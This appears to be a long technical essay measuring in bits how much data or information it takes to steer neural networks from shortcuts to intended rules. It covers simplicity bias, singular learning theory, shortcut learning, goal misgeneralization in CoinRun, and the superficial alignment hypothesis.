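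Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about intended generalisation. First, it counts two networks as the same function if they agree on the 100 test images. Like the MNIST estimates in the previous section, it therefore cannot distinguish a network that reads digits anywhere in the image from one that relies on the digits being centred. Second, training stopped as soon as the network fitted every example, whereas large language models train on vast amounts of text without predicting it perfectly. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias present at the start of training.

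### Simplicity across domains

The bias would be of limited use elsewhere if it were specific to small logical functions or to images. Goldblum and colleagues looked for it in data that the networks were not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on these images. Convolutional networks were designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are related, but the tables have no such structure.

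The networks generalised anyway, and compression explains much of the reason. The researchers use a standard guarantee under which, with high probability, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the compressed size of the trained network in bits, n is the number of examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, trained on 100,000 examples, with δ = 5%, the limit is about 19 percentage points. For real tables, the guarantees accounted for most of the networks' measured performance.

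They also measured the probability that GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) assigned to number sequences of different complexity, defining complexity by the shortest expression for each sequence in a small language of arithmetic expressions. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Language models with random, untrained weights also favoured simple continuations, so part of the preference comes from the architecture rather than the training text.

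These results make a general preference for simple functions quite credible, but they don't establish which language simplicity should be measured in. The researchers chose the arithmetic expressions, and a compressed network is short relative to a particular compression scheme. Two rules with similar lengths in those languages could still have very different probabilities in a network.

### When short and simple come apart

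Under the short-program prior, a rule with a single 20-bit program has probability 2^−20. A rule with no program shorter than 24 bits, but with 64 programs of that length, has probability 64 × 2^−24 = 2^−18, so it is four times as probable. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, an online essay, argues on these grounds that having many codes (here, programs) is another way for a function to be simple. In a neural network, the codes are settings of continuous parameters, so we measure the volume they occupy instead of counting them.

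Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how that volume changes as data accumulate. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which each setting of the parameters has a posterior weight. The free energy of a region of parameters is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so the region with the lowest free energy dominates. For n examples, it is approximately

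**free energy ≈ nL + λ log n**

L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of good parameters shrinks as the data require more precision.

In a model with a single parameter w whose best value is zero, only values of w with a loss below about 1/n remain plausible after n examples. If the loss is w², w must lie within about n^(−1/2) of zero, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, w need only lie within about n^(−1/4), so λ = 1/4. If w has no effect on the loss, λ = 0. Specifying w takes λ log₂ n bits. With a million examples, that is about 10 bits for the w² loss, 5 for the w⁴ loss and none when w has no effect. A solution with many flat directions is called degenerate, and it has a low λ.

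This makes λ a kind of description length, since it measures how many bits of precision the parameters need for a given amount of data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) formalises the link by proving that there is a two-part code (a model plus corrections, as described earlier) whose extra length for large datasets depends on λ. But λ is specific to an architecture and a data distribution, and it can differ from the length of the shortest program for the same function.

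Error correction is one example. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) considers a machine that reads a program from a tape and may misread each symbol with some small probability, which acts as a continuous parameter. The paper shows that programs that correct these errors as they run have tighter upper bounds on λ.

Suppose that misreading any one of a program's 100 bits makes its answer wrong. If each bit is misread with probability ε, the chance of a wrong answer is proportional to ε. If the loss is the squared error in the output probabilities, it is proportional to ε², so each bit contributes 1/2 to λ, for a total of 50.

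Now suppose a longer program runs the same 100 bits three times and takes a majority vote. A wrong answer now requires misreadings in two of the three runs, so its probability is proportional to ε² and the loss to ε⁴. Each of the 100 bits therefore contributes only 1/4 to λ. If the voting instructions add 20 unprotected bits, λ is 25 + 10 = 35. This is 15 lower than for the shorter program, which gives the longer program an advantage of 15 × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 299 bits, with a million examples. A prior based only on program length would favour the shorter program by 20 bits.

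It is unknown whether ordinary training favours error-correcting solutions in neural networks, because the theory describes Bayesian learning and the evidence that SGD resembles it comes from the small experiments above. The example still shows that predicting the favoured solution from program length alone can give the wrong answer.

Suppose the intended rule and a rival fit the training data equally well, but the intended rule's λ is higher by 1. The nL terms in the formula cancel, and the rival's advantage is log₂ n bits, which is about 10 bits after 1,000 examples and 20 after a million. The advantage grows even with data on which the rules agree, because each rule is a region of parameters and such data shrink the intended rule's region faster than the rival's. In the earlier examples, such data left the odds unchanged because each rule had a fixed probability.

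Discriminating examples reverse this, because their contribution grows in proportion to n while the penalty grows only with log n. If one example in 1,000 discriminates, and labels are right 90% of the time as before, the intended rule catches up after about 4,800 examples.

### Building in a different bias

Developers already change a network's bias in ways that have little to do with general simplicity. Max-pooling, for instance, keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, so a feature's exact position matters less. When Mingard and colleagues added it to a convolutional network in the 2020 study, the average error on a two-class clothing task fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most accurate function they found became more probable under both SGD and the Bayesian approximation.

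Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, also helps. Shifting digits around the frame while keeping their labels would favour a network that reads them anywhere over one that relies on centring. The developer's choice of alteration adds information about what was intended, which reworking the dataset could not do by itself. A developer who shifts the digits knows that position should not matter. Turning the digits upside down with their labels unchanged would teach the network that a 6 and a 9 can look alike.

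A more general method is to write down the desired bias as a probability distribution and train it into the network. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) drew many artificial languages from a Bayesian model's prior and trained a network on each in turn. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next one from less data. The resulting network could learn formal linguistic patterns from few examples, as the Bayesian model does. It could also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences, which such Bayesian models usually can't handle.

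Distillation of this kind supplies some of the necessary bits in the earlier stage, so the later training data can supply fewer. If a language has probability 2^−200 under a network's original bias and 2^−20 under the distilled one, examples of that language need to supply 180 fewer bits. The researchers supplied those bits when they chose the prior and sampled from it. To favour an intended generalisation in the same way, developers would need to generate many tasks for which that kind of generalisation is correct.

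## How much data does it take to move a model from a shortcut to the intended rule?

A shortcut is a rule that is easy to learn, works on the training data and fails when conditions change. For instance, networks trained on photographs tend to classify objects by texture. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that such a network might misclassify a hairless cat because its wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. A network whose bias favours a shortcut can still learn the intended rule if the training data include enough examples where the shortcut fails.

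Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a way to calculate how many are enough. They treat training as compression, using a two-part code like the one in the first section (a model plus corrections). An idealised learner chooses the rule with the lowest total of

**description length + N × excess cost per label**

where N is the number of training examples. The excess cost is the average number of bits a label takes beyond what its own randomness makes unavoidable. A rule that gives every label its true probability has an excess cost of zero.

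The learner pays for the description once but pays the excess cost again for every example. If the intended rule has a longer description and a lower excess cost, it starts behind and catches up at a constant rate. Setting the two totals equal and solving for N gives the crossover point:

**N = (extra description length of the intended rule) / (its advantage in bits per label)**

Suppose the shortcut takes 500 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 2,500. Encoding each label takes 0.05 more bits with the shortcut than with the intended rule. The intended rule therefore gives the shorter total description once there are more than 2,000 / 0.05 = 40,000 examples.

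| Training examples | Total for the shortcut | Total for the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 40,000 | 2,500 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 100,000 | 5,500 bits | 2,500 bits |

If the intended rule has no advantage per label, it stays 2,000 bits behind however large the dataset is.

A perfect rule has an advantage of about 0.05 bits per example over a shortcut that is right 99.44% of the time, if the shortcut's predictions are well calibrated. The shortcut would then fail on about 220 of the 40,000 examples, and these failures would supply the 2,000 bits at roughly 9 bits each. (The figure in the first section was 2.54 bits per failure because the labels there were noisy.) If the shortcut failed on only one example in 10,000, the crossover would come at about 1.36 million examples, with only about 136 failures among them.

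In these calculations, the reference distribution gives a rule of length L a probability of 2^−L, where L is measured for a particular learner. The tolerance is loose because only the rule the learner mainly follows matters.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a digit is at least 5, and the intended rule uses the digit's shape. Each image comes from one of two "environments". In one, low digits are usually green and high digits are usually red, and in the other this pairing is reversed.

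In the first set-up, three quarters of the images come from the same environment, so colour alone gives the right label 75% of the time, while shape always does. An ideal colour rule needs 0.81 more bits to encode each label than the shape rule does. Every 1,000 bits of extra description length for the shape rule should therefore delay the switch to shape by about 1,230 images.

The researchers measured a rule's description length by how quickly a network learns it. They trained networks on images in which only one feature still predicted the label. In this measure, a sender transmits the labels one at a time, encoding each with the predictions of a network trained on the labels already sent. The early labels take many bits, and the number of bits per label falls as the network learns. The description length is the total number of bits above the final per-label level, so a rule that the network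 learns from a few examples has a short description.

They then trained networks on the full task with different amounts of data and checked which feature each one relied on. The networks switched from colour to shape at about the predicted dataset size. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched more gradually than the idealised learner, using both features near the switching point.

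This is good evidence for the formula in small networks, but the result is narrow. The description lengths come from the learning curves of the same kind of network, so the experiment shows that how fast a network learns each rule on its own predicts which one it follows when both are available. It doesn't show that the length of a computer program would predict the same thing. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, and each candidate rule used a separate set of features, which is rarely true of real tasks.

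### When more data make things worse

The formula also predicts a second crossover if a more complex rule predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does. Beyond that point, more data move the learner away from the intended rule.

To test this, the researchers balanced the environments so that colour alone did not predict the label, and flipped 15% of the labels. They also added a watermark to the edge of each image, drawn from one set of 50 random patterns in the first environment and a different set of 50 in the second. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can identify the environment, and the environment and colour together give the label exactly. The shape rule is right only 85% of the time, so encoding the labels with it takes 0.61 more bits per label.

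As predicted, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and moved to the watermark rule with more data. That rule is useless in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network using the robust rule.

There may be no dataset size between the two crossovers at which the learner selects the intended rule. If the intended rule only beats the shortcut above 40,000 examples, but the complex rule beats the intended rule above 30,000, the intended rule never has the lowest total, and collecting more or less data would not change that.

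Correcting the flipped labels would be a better remedy in this experiment than limiting the data. The watermark rule's only advantage is that it predicts those flipped labels. If all the labels were correct, the shape rule would predict them just as well, and the second crossover would disappear. Correcting labels won't always work, because in some tasks the environment does carry information about the right answer.

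### How easily a network can extract a feature

The formula needs a description length for each rule, and several earlier studies looked at what makes a rule easy for a network to learn. Hermann and colleagues created inputs with two features, a "core" feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was never more reliable than that. They then made the shortcut easier to pick up by multiplying its signal.

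When the shortcut's signal was multiplied by a large enough number, networks could prefer the shortcut even when it was the less reliable feature. Linear models were relatively unbiased, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. An image network behaved similarly when the features were the colours of a circle and a square and the shortcut's shape was larger. Program length can't explain this preference, because multiplying a signal by 64 hardly changes the length of a program that reads it. A measure based on how fast the network learns might explain it.

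For language models, the corresponding property is extractability. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, started from the apparent contradiction that researchers could read detailed grammatical information out of a language model's internal activity, yet the model often ignored that information after training on a specific task. To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect a feature from the model's internal activity and calculated how many bits it took to send the answers, much as Marty and colleagues later did.

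Models were more likely to rely on features that were easier to extract, even when those features predicted the labels less well. If a grammatical feature is as easy to extract as the identity of a word, a model may need few or no discriminating examples to use it. Lovering and colleagues caution that they had not shown that extractability causes models to rely on a feature.

The network's architecture also matters. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained small networks from scratch on an invented language in which "thrice" before a symbol means its translation appears three times. The training data included every symbol alone, but only some of them with "thrice". A network could learn what "thrice" means, or memorise the cases in the training data and ignore the word everywhere else.

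Both rules fit all the training data, so there are no discriminating examples. More examples of "thrice" still help, because the memorising rule needs a longer list of exceptions. The researchers measured how many bits each network needed for the answers that each rule gives to the unseen cases:

| Network | Examples with "thrice" | Bits if "thrice" means three times | Bits if the network ignores "thrice" |
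|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 6 | 190 | 43 |
| Convolutional | 24 | 20 | 122 |
| Transformer | 24 | 846 | 38 |
| Transformer | 36 | 213 | 9 |

The table converts the paper's figures from nats. Totals for different numbers of examples are not directly comparable because the number of unseen cases changes. The convolutional network switched rules somewhere between 6 and 24 examples. The Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, still favoured memorising after 36. These networks were tiny and had no earlier training, and pretraining on a large body of text can change such preferences considerably.

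### Small shares of discriminating examples

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured that change in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They built 20 tasks by pairing each of four linguistic rules with each of five surface rules. In one task, the label could depend on whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or on whether the sentence contains the word "the".

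The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a specific task) on examples where the two rules agreed. In some versions, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the examples with ones where only the linguistic rule was right. They tested the model on new kinds of sentences where the rules disagreed. They compared twelve models they had pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words with the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

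With 10,000 training examples, these percentages correspond to 10, 30 and 100 discriminating examples. By the formula, an ideal code based on the surface rule needs about 114 bits to encode the whole set if 0.1% of the labels contradict that rule, about 295 bits at 0.3% and about 808 bits at 1%. If a model switches rules between two of these percentages, its gap in description length should lie between the corresponding numbers of bits.

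| Words in pretraining | Discriminating examples at the switch, out of 10,000 | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | No complete switch by 100 | More than about 808 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 | 295 to 808 bits |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 | 114 to 295 bits |
| About 30 billion | Already partway through the switch at 0 | Near zero on average |

The reference distribution here is the pretrained model, and the intended region contains models that mostly follow the linguistic rule on the new sentences. The figures are rough because they assume fine-tuning finds the shortest total description, and because they combine 20 tasks that differ a lot. For example, the models had little bias toward rules based on sentence length but a strong bias toward rules based on capital letters.

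The public RoBERTa needed 10 discriminating examples to switch from a shortcut based on whether the sentence was in title case to a rule about irregular past-tense verbs. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words switched reliably only with 100 examples.

Most of the models could already detect the linguistic features. Warstadt and colleagues checked this with tasks that had no competing surface rule, and excluded runs that failed. Models therefore seem to learn to represent features some time before they learn which ones to use. It is less clear how much of the public RoBERTa's advantage comes from training on more words, because it also trained on a wider range of text than the other models.

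In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same pattern holds in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to write positive text when a target feature was present in the prompt and negative text when it was absent. In one task, the target was a film rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating.

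On some tasks, the model needed no discriminating examples to earn a high reward on prompts that contained only the shortcut. On three others it needed 1%, 5% and 50%, and the share rose as the target became harder to extract.

The 50% figure probably doesn't show a switch to the intended rule. In that task, three quarters of the training prompts called for negative text, and the model's reward collapsed on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest the model had learned to write negative text every time.

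Training included prompts with both features, with neither and with only the shortcut, but never with only the target. Another unintended rule, "write positive text if both features are present", therefore fits the training data as well as the intended rule does. Adding more prompts with only the shortcut could not separate these two rules, because both require negative text on those prompts. On most of the harder tasks, the models did not reliably learn to respond to the target alone.

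### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

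The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random position in some levels. Moving it in 2% of the levels, or 2,000, greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further.

Fewer than 2,000 of those levels may have contradicted the shortcut, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of test levels, and an agent trained with the coin always on the right got it in 59.1%. The small difference might come entirely from better obstacle avoidance. If an agent running right also hit the coin by accident in about 55% of the 2,000 levels, only about 900 would have penalised it for running right.

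This is hard to convert into bits. A level involves a long series of actions, and the reward does not assign a probability to a single right answer, so there is no number of bits per label to put into the formula.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) scattered the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level during training, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

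The few percent that was enough for CoinRun is not enough for every task. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that a mouse heading for the corner still ends up near the cheese most of the time, so each of these mazes gives the intended rule only a small advantage.

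### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, every example labelled 1 might be a positive film review and every example labelled 0 a negative restaurant review. They tested the models on 1,200 cases where the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

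The original GPT-3 and a version further trained to follow instructions both strongly favoured sentiment over features such as length or punctuation. When the task was to compare two passages, the original tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning.

The researchers also tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature. The table shows how often the models' answers matched that feature, averaged over tasks. A figure of 50% would mean no preference.

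| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction naming the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some discriminating examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

For the developer, specifying which of the two candidate rules is intended takes one bit. The instruction supplies that bit in plain English, but the instruction-trained model's answers matched the intended feature only slightly more than half the time. How much evidence the model needs depends on its own bias. When the intended rule was about punctuation, this model kept following sentiment despite instructions and examples that distinguished the two rules. We can't calculate from these percentages how many extra bits the model needs, because a model may follow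 one rule on some inputs and the other rule on the rest.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and RoBERTa are all several generations old, and the 2026 experiments by Marty and colleagues used small networks, so these results are weak evidence of how many examples a current frontier model would need. The RoBERTa results suggest that more pretraining lowers that number when the intended rule is useful in ordinary text. When developers want an unusual rule, a stronger bias could raise it, as GPT-3's bias towards sentiment suggests.

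### Knowing which rival to rule out

Ten sentences or 2,000 game levels can be enough when researchers know exactly which rival rule they need to contradict. In these experiments, they knew because they had built that rule into the data. Developers of a real system usually don't know which rule to contradict.

Suppose a model could use any of 1,000 features as a shortcut, and ruling out each one takes 50 discriminating examples. Developers who know which shortcut the model will use need 50 examples, while those who don't may need 50,000 if each example contradicts only one shortcut. In that case, the information needed to identify one feature out of 1,000, about 10 bits, saves 49,950 examples.

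Varying many features at once can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If each example contradicted a random half of the 1,000 shortcuts, about 100 examples would contradict a given shortcut 50 times. But the variation has to include the feature that matters. The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in their layouts and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Even Langosco and colleagues, who designed that experiment, had to run further tests to find out whether their agent had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level or simply to move right. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different shortcut from the part that chooses actions. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow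 line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in the training data had indicated whether colour or shape should matter.

Examining a trained model can provide some of the missing knowledge about rival rules. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers and checking that the classifiers use them. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it identified ten candidate features. The check removes a feature from an example without changing the correct label, and measures how much the model's prediction changes. BERT and its successor RoBERTa both relied on nine of the ten. The test of the remaining feature used only 27 pairs of examples and had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so it doesn't rule that feature out.

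Developers can then write discriminating examples for the shortcuts they find. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a version of this for problems where a model must decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Superficial properties of these problems often correlate with the answer. To weaken the correlations, the researchers made small changes to problems that reverse the answer. For example, they might add the one rule that completes a proof and delete another rule with the same conclusion, so that the number of rules with that conclusion stays the same. The correlations they measured became much weaker, but the researchers warn that a network could still exploit more complicated combinations of features.

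## How little information does it take to adapt a pretrained model?

RoBERTa needed fewer discriminating examples after more pretraining, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied some of the information needed to select the intended generalisation. Researchers have since tried to measure how much more information pretrained models need for ordinary tasks, such as solving maths problems or following instructions.

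The idea that adapting a pretrained model takes little information is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 in *LIMA*, which reported that 1,000 examples could teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions well. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. "Alignment" here means any later training, not only training for safety.

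We can't tell how much information a thousand examples contain from their number alone. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) made the hypothesis more precise by counting bits.

### Task complexity

In their definition, a task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at a target score is

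**the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score reaches the target.**

In the conditional version, the program can read a model's weights, and their length doesn't count toward the program's length. The difference between the program lengths in the two versions is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

Access to a pretrained language model could greatly shorten the program needed to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. A program that solves 90% of these problems on its own has to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. A program that can use a language model may only need to give it instructions. The hypothesis is that many complex tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available.

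As with Kolmogorov complexity, only upper bounds are available, so the researchers built programs and measured their lengths. They used Python and did not count the code of its libraries. Their programs contain one of three things:

- **Compressed data.** The program fine-tunes the model on training examples stored inside it and then answers the question. The model itself compresses the examples, so a token (a word or part of a word) that it finds easy to predict takes few bits.
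- **Small weight changes.** The program stores an adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies the model's weights. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, writes the change to each large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables.
- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt containing a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights alone.

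The reference distribution here gives each L-bit Python script, which can read the model's weights, a probability of about 2^−L. The intended region contains every script that reaches the target score. If one such script is L bits long, at most about L bits are missing, as with the 120-bit addition rule.

### Program lengths for three tasks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo3 (7 billion) and Olmo3 (32 billion). The tasks were GSM8K, translating English into French, and following instructions that a computer can check, such as "do not use commas". They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

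| Pretrained model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, maths | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, maths | About 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B, maths | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3 7B, instructions | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |
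| SmolLM3, maths | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems, and Olmo3 7B scored 22.63 on translation. The first half-kilobyte therefore produced most of the gain. For Olmo3 32B, the next 1.2 million bits added only 6.2 percentage points.

Much of that half-kilobyte is ordinary code. The script for a prompting program takes 3,704 bits without the prompt. If the two shortest programs in the table use prompts, as most of the shortest programs in the study do, their compressed prompts take only about 650 and 290 bits.

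The 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 are misleading in the other direction, because they overstate the information needed. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take about 50 billion bits, so this program evidently stores a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The researchers estimate that the fine-tuning dataset contains about 30 million bits. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be more than 1,000 times shorter. The study included programs that retrain on the full dataset, but with partly different learning rates, which may be why none matched this score.

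Checkpoints that had already been through post-training (the developers' own training after pretraining) needed far less information. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved their scores, and the researchers conclude that less than a kilobyte is enough for strong performance. SmolLM3's best maths score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

Post-training had already put the necessary bits into the weights, where the program can use them without having to contain them. The developers' post-training included the training data for both the maths and the instruction tasks, which the researchers acknowledge may explain some of the effect.

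### Critics of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) separates style from ability. On maths and multi-step reasoning questions, models' formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but their scores kept rising with more examples, roughly following a power law. The paper attributes these gains mainly to better reasoning. It also reports that post-training can help a model use knowledge from after its pretraining ended.

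Pretraining can't reduce the number of bits needed to specify new facts. A random ten-digit telephone number that the model has never seen takes about 33 bits to specify, however good the model is.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the definition must include the target score. A task can take little information to do fairly well but a great deal to do as well as possible. They accept that the highest scores may need much more information, since even their longest programs did not raise Olmo3 32B's maths score far beyond 78.4%.

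This reply makes the two sets of results compatible but leaves the hypothesis hard to refute. The researchers don't say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, because they see no principled threshold. They also could not estimate the complexity of the tasks without a model, so they have no measurement of how much pretraining reduced it.

Another objection concerns which part of the model has to change. Chen and colleagues (2025) called knowledge superficial if a model could use it after retraining only its output layer, the last step in producing words. By that standard, GSM8K needs more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs that changed only this layer were neither short nor accurate compared with their other programs. They see no reason to restrict the definition to one layer. That seems right if the question is how many bits are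 needed, because a short program can change any part of a model.

### Training 13 parameters

Some of the smallest weight changes come from reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion weights by adjusting only 13 numbers. Each number controls how much of a fixed random pattern to add to the model's weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

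The model then solved 91% of GSM8K problems. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. On a set of six maths benchmarks that includes harder ones, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. The 13 parameters take up 208 bits, not counting the code that applies them, and produced about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

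The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the reference distribution is centred on a post-trained model. The result therefore doesn't mean that 208 bits can turn a raw pretrained model into one that is good at mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well.

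Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse with the same 13 parameters, reaching 83%. Morris and colleagues' explanation is that it trains the model to reproduce everything in a worked solution, including many details of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right. They add that a reward depends only on the answer, so over many attempts the useful features stand out from the rest.

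### Bits per reward and per comparison

A reward for a right or wrong answer carries very little information. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares it with supervised learning on a one-token answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, showing it the answer provides −log₂ p bits. Telling it only whether its own attempt was right provides an average of

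**−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.**

| Chance that the model is right | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The average is close to zero when success is rare, which is why reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds fairly often.

Long attempts also reduce the information a model gets per token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so reinforcement learning provided less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. The essay warns that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less.

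In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines used the same reasoning to predict that small adapters would be enough for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, that is at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for the model has about 3 million parameters, and it performed as well as training all the weights.

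Many developers also train models on people's preferences between two answers. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that each comparison provides about 1 to 2 bits. Naming the better of two answers provides at most 1 bit on average. Getting 2 bits would require a finer scale, such as four equally likely degrees of preference.

Rater errors reduce these amounts further. If a rater picks the answer the developers would want 75% of the time, each comparison provides at most 0.19 bits about the developers' preferences. Supplying ten missing bits would therefore take at least 10 perfect comparisons or about 53 of these noisy ones. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a channel with two stages, from what people want to what they judge, and from their judgement to the feedback they give. The stage with the lower capacity limits how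 much information can get through.

### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often improves a model within tens or hundreds of training steps, which is surprising if it provides so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that calls itself speculative, proposes that the few bits it provides all concern success at the task. Most of the bits in pretraining help to predict text unrelated to the task. On this account, reinforcement learning works when the pretrained model is already only a few bits away from the desired behaviour, and it could not teach a model a language from scratch.

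*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) supports the second part with a proof that, in the worst case, a learner rewarded only for the final outcome needs exponentially many rewards to improve much on its starting model. The learner can avoid this by checking each token as the model writes. Suppose an answer has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It gets the whole answer right about once in a million attempts, but if it can check each step before going on, it needs about 40 tries at individual steps.

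In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for what reinforcement learning had changed in a small Qwen model. Training had raised the model's accuracy on 120 hard competition problems from 10.00% to 19.32%, and the trained model usually began with the word "Alright". Forcing the original model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.23%, which is 35% of the gain from training. Naming one token out of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits.

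Recovering most of the rest required far more information. The researchers generated answers with the original model but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. But 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and the trained model had to select them for every problem. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect. A change that affects few tokens can therefore still have a long description.

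### From a short program to a large region

Even if half a kilobyte of instructions is enough to get good answers, most ways of fitting the training data may not produce the intended behaviour. A 4,358-bit program guarantees only that the intended region has a probability of at least about 2^−4,358 before training. How many bits are missing after training depends on the other ways of fitting the same data, which we can't learn about by measuring one program.

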